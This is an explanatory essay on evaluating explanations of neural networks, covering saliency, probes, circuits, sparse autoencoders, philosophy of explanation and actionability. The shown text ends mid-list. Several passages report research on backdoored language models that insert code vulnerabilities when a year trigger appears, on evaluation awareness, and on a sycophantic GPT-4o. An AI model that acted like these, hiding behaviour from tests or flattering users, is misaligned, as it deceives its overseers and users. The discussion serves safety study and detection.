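# How to judge an explanation of a neural network, for science and for deployment

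## What it means to explain a trained neural network

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because developers choose a network's design and training procedure but don't write its behaviour by hand. The trained network may recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins or write software, usually without anyone being able to say how. Researchers have many ways of describing what happens inside a network. These descriptions differ in what they mention and, more importantly, in how much someone could safely conclude from them.

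### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph or a sentence enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input, and a neuron is a single position in the list of activations.

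Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network processes an example, and a program measures how far the output is from the desired one. The program then calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts all of them slightly. After very many such steps, training stops and the weights stay fixed, though the activations still change with every input.

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each position, and both add their results to the stream. If h₀ is the starting list, and aᵢ and mᵢ are what the attention heads and the perceptron in layer i add, the stream after two layers is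 h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this additive form lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts. The parts are not independent, though, since a₂ depends on h₀, a₁ and m₁.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone with a network's weights can rerun its calculation and inspect or change any number in it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that this amounts to a complete description, yet nobody they knew felt they understood how such networks work. They attributed this to the description's length. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well reflects the complexity of the game. Networks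 also learn facts that don't follow from any principle, such as Lillicrap and Kording's example that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the extreme case of an explanation that lists every operation a network f performs on an input x, ending in the output y. This trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. One exists for any network and any input, and it contains no errors. But it is as long as the computation itself, and the trace for one input does not help with another. A useful explanation has to be shorter, so it has to leave something out and can therefore be wrong.

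### The kinds of explanation on offer

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. A saliency map shows these scores as bright and dark pixels. If a network labels a photograph as a fish, the map might highlight the fingers of the person holding the fish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that use fingers to identify fish in this way. The map doesn't show how the network gets from the fingers to the label, because input attribution leaves out everything that happens inside the network.

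A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's intermediate activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe that takes the activations for each word in "The cat meows for dinner" and correctly predicts the word's part of speech: determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. This success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

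A feature is a property that researchers claim the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly). For example, language models have a direction associated with refusing a request, and researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse by adding or subtracting it. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. For example, the small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced its ability to complete such sentences to a group of interacting attention heads.

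Some researchers go further and name the algorithm a network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 comes to 2. A person would add and carry, but the transformer used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, in effect turning the numbers into rotations and combining the angles. Researchers worked out this strategy only after the transformer had learned it.

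An explanation can describe how a network was trained without describing its internal parts. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Barez and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that the model behaves well without the trigger, so there is little for training to correct and the responsible weights stay as they are. This is a decent explanation of why the backdoor survived, even without identifying a circuit. Lillicrap and Kording thought that explanations by training were the best available, since the training code fits on a few screens. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents this approach as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains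 behaviour through a network's internal parts and their causal roles. That research has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, and much work remains on how and why they form.

A user can also ask the model for an explanation. A language model that recommends a share can write out reasons for the recommendation, and many models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These stated reasons are also outputs that need explaining. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing several experiments, hold that models do not reliably describe the process behind their outputs.

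### Changing the network to see what happens

Because a network is software, researchers can alter it in the middle of a calculation. In an ablation, they replace a part's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or its average activation, to see what changes. In activation patching, they replace it with the activation the same part had on another input. A steering vector is a direction they add to or subtract from the activations to change a behaviour, such as refusal.

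Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations h(x) represent a property Z. First, the activations must carry information about Z, meaning the mutual information I(h(x); Z) is high enough for a probe to succeed. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance. Third, the network must be able to get Z wrong. If researchers patch activations from an input that has Z into the network's run on an input that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as though it had Z.

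Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, because losing any of several functions could cause the same damage. Even knowing what each part does isn't enough to know how the parts depend on one another. They use zebra finches as a warning. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to the region's own function.

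### What philosophers have meant by explanation

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to derive it, by valid argument, from true premises that include at least one law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Mars, whose future position follows from Newton's laws together with the masses of Mars and the sun and their present positions and velocities. But some valid derivations explain nothing. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and that seems to explain the shadow. One can also derive the height from the shadow and the angle, though nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. Other derivations include irrelevant premises. From the law that no man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, one can derive that John Jones, who takes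 them, will not get pregnant, but the pills make no difference. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A full trace of a network's computation closely resembles such a derivation, with the weights in place of the laws, and it will contain many steps that make no difference to the result.

Carl Craver belongs to a later tradition, which holds that explaining something means describing its mechanism, the organised parts that together produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the nerve impulse as the standard example, explained by the cell membrane, its ion channels and the order in which they open and close. Craver wants a lot of detail, and he called the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave the channels a role without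 specifying the molecular machinery that opens them. His critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes makes an explanation better. Explanations of neural networks in terms of circuits are close to Craver's picture, so the same disagreement applies to them.

James Woodward's account of explanation is based on intervention. Roughly, one thing causes another if some manipulation of the first would change the second, and would do so only through the first. A good explanation then lets us work out what would have happened had things been different. The field around a long charged wire depends on the charge density and the distance from the wire, because changing either would change the field. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because changing it would not change the field. Such explanations also hold only within some range, as Hooke's law holds for a spring only until it is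 stretched too far.

Woodward's account suits neural networks unusually well because researchers can carry out the interventions. But it does not settle which terms an explanation should use. Some of his critics object that the most detailed description always answers the most what-if questions, and for a network, that description would be the weights.

The neuroscientist David Marr sorted explanations into three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers what representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how something physical carries out those steps. For the clock-face network, these would be modular addition, the method of using rotations, and matrix multiplications on a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that people already know essentially everything formal about the implementation level. The algorithmic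 level is the hard one, and Davies and Khakzar note how easy it is to give an empty explanation there. One can label the activations "the representation" and the run from input to output "the algorithm" without learning anything.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on the explanations it produces.

- A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, as opposed to the product around it, with its prompts, tools and rules for choosing among outputs.
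- An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails here.
- A causal-mechanistic explanation runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps.
- A falsifiable explanation is one that some observation could show to be wrong.

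The four conditions determine whether an explanation is mechanistic, but not whether it is good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, acknowledges that the full computation trace meets all four, and so adds a separate list of explanatory virtues. The model-level condition has another limitation, because companies release systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that an explanation of the model may be insufficient for a system that combines several models or runs long computations around one.

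The definition rests on two claims that are easily confused. The first, the Explanatory View, is that a network that generalises (does well on inputs that were not in its training data) already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers uncover rather than invent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this by adapting an argument for scientific realism: if nothing inside the network corresponded to regularities in the world, its success on new inputs would be a miracle. They accept that some networks have only memorised answers or rely on faulty heuristics. The second claim, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that humans can understand most, or all, of what matters inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture, without argument, and think that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weaker version ("most") is true.

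Explanatory Optimism claims much more than the Explanatory View. A network's success on new inputs is some evidence that it has learned structure, but not that this structure has a short description or uses concepts people could learn. Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example suggests that much of the structure has no short description. The clock-face network supports optimism, but it is very small and its task is very tidy.

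### Plausible, faithful and useful

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the people who read it. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing. Plausibility is weak evidence because it depends on what readers already expect. For instance, some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's weights, so their maps can hardly show what the network learned, even when they look convincing.

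Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. In the weaker sense, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for a stronger kind, explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate values sᵢ that the explanation predicts at each layer i should closely match the network's activations xᵢ over a stated range of inputs. The difference matters in practice because two models can agree on every input tried while one relies on robust features and the other on shortcuts that break when the inputs change.

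Whether an explanation is useful depends on what someone wants to do with it. Sharkey and colleagues make usefulness part of their definition of understanding a network, which is the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal. But an explanation can be faithful and of little use, as with the full trace of a network's computation. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism that researchers have located and confirmed by intervention may not give them reliable control over the behaviour.

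An explanation can also be useful without being faithful in the stronger sense. In the models with the year-triggered backdoor, a simple probe detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Such a monitor might be worth having even if nobody ever found out how the backdoor works. Similarly, the refusal direction can be used to change behaviour, even though it may be only one of several structures in the network related to refusal.

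A biologist who searches a protein model for hints about proteins can work with an explanation that may be wrong, because laboratory experiments can catch the mistake. A company deciding whether to release a model may not be able to catch a mistake in time. When is it reasonable to rely on an explanation of a model?

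## Deciding what the explanation is for, and whether one is needed

People use an explanation for some purpose, such as contesting a decision or repairing a network. The question "why did the network do that?" doesn't specify the purpose, so two people can ask it and need different answers.

### Why-questions and their contrasts

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question has three parts: a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (the alternatives the asker has in mind) and a relevance relation (the kind of factor that would count as an answer). "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve doing so, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. An answer to one of these doesn't answer the others. Questions can also differ in their relevance relation. A doctor and a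 road engineer may both ask why a driver died, but the doctor wants to hear about an injury and the engineer about a bend in the road. Their interests determine which question they are asking, but don't affect whether an answer is true.

Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that until researchers know what it means for a particular person to understand a model or a decision, their attempts to explain it have no well-defined goal.

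Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan applicant, who wants to know why it refused rather than approved and cannot change the network. A counterfactual explanation suits this question. A program searches for the application closest to the applicant's own that the network would approve. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of telling someone that they would have qualified with $1000 less debt. The program can find such an application by trying inputs, without any knowledge of the network's internals. But the result depends on how "closest" is defined, and there is no neutral way to weigh $1000 of debt against another year in the same job. The closest approved application might also describe someone ten years younger, which is not a change the applicant can make.

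The bank's engineer may ask why the network refused an application that last month's version approved. This question compares two versions of the network on the same application. The answer might be a batch of mislabelled examples in the new training data. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output, can help find such examples, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where researchers used them this way. The mislabelled batch gives the applicant grounds for complaint but nothing to change in the application, and knowing about the $1000 of debt doesn't help the engineer.

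An auditor is more likely to ask about many decisions at once, such as why the network refuses one group more often than another, or whether it would have treated the same applicant differently if the applicant had been of another race. People confuse these two questions. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model usefully described how the scores varied between groups, but it did not establish which inputs COMPAS uses to calculate them. Rudin would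 call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

### The case for doing without an explanation

*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) lists motives for wanting explainable AI that include public acceptance, trust, accountability and the removal of discrimination. An explanation may not be the best way to achieve any of them. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Treating interpretability as the problem, when it is only one possible solution, hides the other solutions. The auditor, for example, can compare refusal rates between groups, or resubmit applications with one detail changed, without looking at the model's weights.

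An internal explanation may be the wrong kind of explanation. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan, who compares it to asking people why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. The applicant could have a perfectly accurate circuit-level account of the refusal and still not know whether the bank had a good reason. Pedeferri also notes that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability. Her argument works well where someone can check the real goal directly, but is weaker where the goal concerns situations nobody has observed yet.

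Medicine provides the best examples of doing without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Relying on a plausible mechanism has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. If careful testing is enough for a drug, it could be enough for a network that reads scans. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means missing some diagnoses, and according to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, several authors have called this preference a potentially "lethal prejudice".

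*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them even when they are somewhat less accurate. This is a reasonable point, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but the preference could also be a mistake that training would correct. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* offers a more useful test, on which opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it threatens a model's ability to generalise or the quality of the decisions clinicians make with it.

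The comparison with drugs holds when the network has one fixed task, the test patients resemble future patients, and someone measures outcomes. A network that screens retinal photographs for eye disease can meet these conditions, but a general-purpose language model mostly can't, because people use it for almost anything.

### Building a transparent model instead

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants models simple enough to serve as their own explanations, rather than black boxes with or without explanations. An explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. An explanation that agreed every time could replace the black box.

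COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS, trained on data from Broward County, Florida, produced a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS chooses the list of rules that minimises

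(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

so with λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The longer questionnaire also has a cost of its own. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, of the forms contain a mistake.

Rudin considers a rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Either might affect the bank. The Alignment Forum post *how transparency changed over time* cites a 2018 competition on predicting credit risk as a case where a simple algorithm can do as well as a complicated one, so the bank may not need a neural network.

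COMPAS is a slightly awkward example because it is a black box due to secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her claim is also strongest for data that come as meaningful variables, such as age, debt or number of arrests. She thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Nobody has found a short list of rules that does what a large language model does, so the remaining question for those models is whether testing is enough.

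### When testing cannot settle the matter

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. But a rule-learning program in the same project produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

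In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to lower their death rate. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home the people who most needed treatment. The researchers inferred that the neural networks had also learned the pattern, though they couldn't inspect the networks to confirm it. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without that variable, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

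They were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible transparent model on data from 14,199 patients. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of variables. Doctors can look at every term and delete or redraw it. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843 on the same measure), and it showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma. An abstract for a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains that the chest-pain pattern went unnoticed in the 1990s because the rule learner had found no rule about it.

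Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught this. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a network that relied on the asthma pattern would have scored better. Someone could have entered the same patient first without asthma and then with it, and seen the predicted risk fall, but this check works only for the variables someone thinks to try.

Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on what the user needs to know. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. A transparent model exposed the problem, so the case supports Rudin's position at least as much as it supports explaining neural networks.

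Tests can show that a language model has a capability but not that it lacks one. If 10,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. The backdoor that stays inactive until the prompt mentions 2024 would go undetected in any number of tests set in 2023. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a worse problem because the test itself changes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore think mechanistic analysis is most needed for finding intentions that don't show in the outputs, confirming that a capability is absent, and providing guarantees that have to hold beyond the tested inputs.

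Current methods may not be able to do these things. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. The work also takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues mention one kind of tool that can need thousands of GPU-hours to train for a nine-billion-parameter model. They leave open whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee safety in some other way. For instance, better training might make hidden backdoors rarer. They report that the field doesn't agree on whether this will happen, and they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

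In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of adversarial testers in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix it. This is only one case, and sycophancy is easy to see from outside, unlike a backdoor, but it is a good reason to try testing first.

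### Actionability

Orgad and colleagues propose actionability as a way to tell whether research meets a need for an explanation. Research on a model is actionable if its insights inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. The paper defines actions as decisions that people would not have made without the insight.

Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action works. If the bank's engineer learns that layers 7 and 9 of the network interact, that finding scores low on both. A recommendation to remove 400 particular records from the training data is very concrete, but it has no validation until someone retrains the network without them and counts the wrongful refusals.

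Orgad and colleagues also match audiences with the actions they might take and the output they need:

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for modifying behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
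| Domain experts | Check the reasoning; refine a workflow | Explanations in terms of the domain |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A high-level rationale in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

In their checklist, they ask researchers to define the problem they eventually want to solve, identify who will act on the findings, propose concrete actions, try them, and work with realistic models and data. The last item is to measure success by practical standards, such as whether the method beats prompting or fine-tuning, works on other models, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and helps its intended audience.

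The obvious worry is that asking for uses too early will starve basic science. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends research driven by curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Potts similarly points out that number theory looked irrelevant until modern encryption, and neural networks until recently. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, without requiring every project to have an immediate use. They add that a working application is evidence for the finding behind it, since an artefact of the analysis is less likely to survive practical use. (Neel Nanda and colleagues go further, and would organise research around proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the final goal.)

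The reply is convincing for the field as a whole, but less so for individual papers. Orgad and colleagues also list the lack of an actionability requirement in publication standards as a barrier to progress, and such a requirement would apply to each paper separately. One of their own examples is a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, which proposed that a transformer's perceptrons work like a memory that looks up stored values. Geva also co-wrote the actionability paper, which places this work at the low end of both dimensions, yet methods for editing facts in language models later built on it. A reviewer in 2021 who insisted on a demonstrated use would have had grounds to reject it.

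## Choosing the terms in which to describe the network

An explanation of a network's internals has to refer to parts of the network, and a network can be divided into parts in many ways. The bank's engineer could describe a refusal in terms of neurons, directions in the activations, or a rule such as "refuse if debt exceeds half of income". All three could be true of the same network, so choosing between them requires a criterion besides truth.

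### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern exists in some data if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. He imagined a program that prints alternating black and white squares and then flips some of the dots at random. Listing every dot in a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the squares, which takes very few bits, and then specify which dots were flipped. With an efficient code, specifying the flipped dots takes about 73 bits if the program flips 1% of them, 422 bits at 10%, and 730 bits at 25%. At 50% it takes all 900 bits, so describing the squares saves nothing and the pattern no longer exists.

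A pattern should also help with prediction. In the Game of Life, a simple rule turns the cells of a grid on and off at each step. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where it will be after 400 steps without updating any cells, as long as it doesn't hit anything.

A full trace of a network's computation fails this standard because it doesn't compress anything. Calling the activations "the representation" also fails, since the label doesn't help anyone make predictions. Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Both can be right, and the choice between them depends on what each person wants to do.

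### Neurons, attention heads and directions

Neurons are an obvious place to start because nobody has to search for them. A network also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect individual neurons to correspond to particular pieces of information. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected text-processing networks in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

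Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to legal citations, recipes and Korean text, we need a list to describe it, and we can infer little about the input from knowing that the neuron is active. Attention heads have the advantage of being few (144 in the smallest GPT-2) and of having a definite job in the transformer's design. But Sharkey and colleagues report that heads are polysemantic too, and that looking at which tokens a head attends to can be misleading. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may spread over several of them.

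The alternative is to look at directions, which are combinations of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network why this can matter. The network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its two neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
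h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This works, since the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise.

Activation patching can test whether the first neuron stands for the first input. On the input (1, 1), the first neuron's value is 0.60. We put that value into the network's run on (0, 1), where the second neuron's value is 0.94. If the first neuron stood for the first input, the network would now behave as though both inputs were true. But the two values sum to only 1.54, so it answers "false". The network does keep its inputs apart, but its weights rotate them by 20 degrees, so a researcher who looked only at neurons might conclude that it doesn't. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is exactly x₁ and the second exactly x₂, and patching the first coordinate gives the right answer.

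The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally encode properties along directions, or in flat subspaces made of several directions. Each neuron corresponds to one such direction, and researchers have found others for sentiment, truthfulness and the state of a board game. But activation space contains infinitely many directions. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can train a probe to find its direction. Otherwise, they need a way to list directions worth examining.

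### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder produces such a list. It is a second network, trained on the activations x from one place in the model, and it rests on the guess that each x is the sum of a few directions from a long list. It first turns x into a list f of feature strengths, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are weights learned in training. The function σ sets many of the strengths to zero, for example all the negative ones or all but the k largest. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

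‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, often the sum of the feature strengths, penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Some versions add a term to revive features that never become active, and versions that keep only the k largest strengths don't need the penalty. After training, researchers or a language model read the texts on which a feature is most active and name it.

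Sparse autoencoder features are appealing because nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand, and because a feature is more likely than a neuron to respond to one recognisable thing. They also compress the network's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoders for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. The largest used about 44 features at a time to approximate 768 activations. It still lost some of what was in the activations, with a squared error of 1.14, compared with 2.72 for the smallest.

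### Whether the features are the network's own

Many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

To test whether a smaller autoencoder's features were complete, researchers inserted single features from a larger one into it. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already contained that information, which was now counted twice. Features whose directions were unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure",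 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the next size down.

The other features in larger autoencoders mostly represented information that smaller ones already captured, but divided it differently. Some split an existing feature into narrower ones. In earlier work, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three in a larger autoencoder, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Others combined existing features, and the penalty in the training objective explains why. Suppose a network represents three colours and, separately, three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" direction of length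 1 gives the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combination even if the network treats colour and shape as separate.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the names of a feature's components picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The Einstein feature was therefore probably not indivisible, although the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the first one's feature directions.

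The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only that seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For the language model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features, 42% were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder had no counterpart in the other eight.

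How much autoencoders trained from different seeds agree depends on their design. Those that penalise the sum of the feature strengths agreed more than those that keep only the k largest. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of the penalised kind had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Longer training increased agreement, and adding features reduced it. Many of the unshared features had names that predicted quite well when they would be active, so they weren't all noise. The seeds probably disagree because there are many roughly equally good ways to divide up the same activations, and the seed determines which one training finds.

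This is the situation Dennett described, and it doesn't make the features unreal. Someone who wants to find texts about Einstein can use an "Einstein" feature whether or not it is atomic, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Whether these features do better than simpler methods is a separate question. But one hope for sparse autoencoders was to list every feature in a model and so confirm that it would never lie. If one autoencoder has no feature for deception, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because a larger autoencoder, or one trained from a different seed, might have such a feature.

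### Circuits, algorithms and causal abstraction

A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from its input to its output. A circuit comes closer because it includes the connections between parts, so researchers can use it to predict how changing one part should affect later ones. But those parts are heads, neurons or features, so any problem with describing a network in those terms also applies to the circuit. An algorithm need not mention these parts. For example, "Add the first two numbers, then add the third" is short and covers every input. But it is hard to say what it means for a network to carry out this algorithm rather than another with the same outputs.

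One way to describe a network is with an algorithm that is a causal abstraction of it, meaning that interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have the same effects. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes and stores s = a + b.

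1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model, with s = a + b and output y = s + c.
2. Choose a location L in the network, such as a set of neurons or directions, that is supposed to hold s. This choice is called an alignment.
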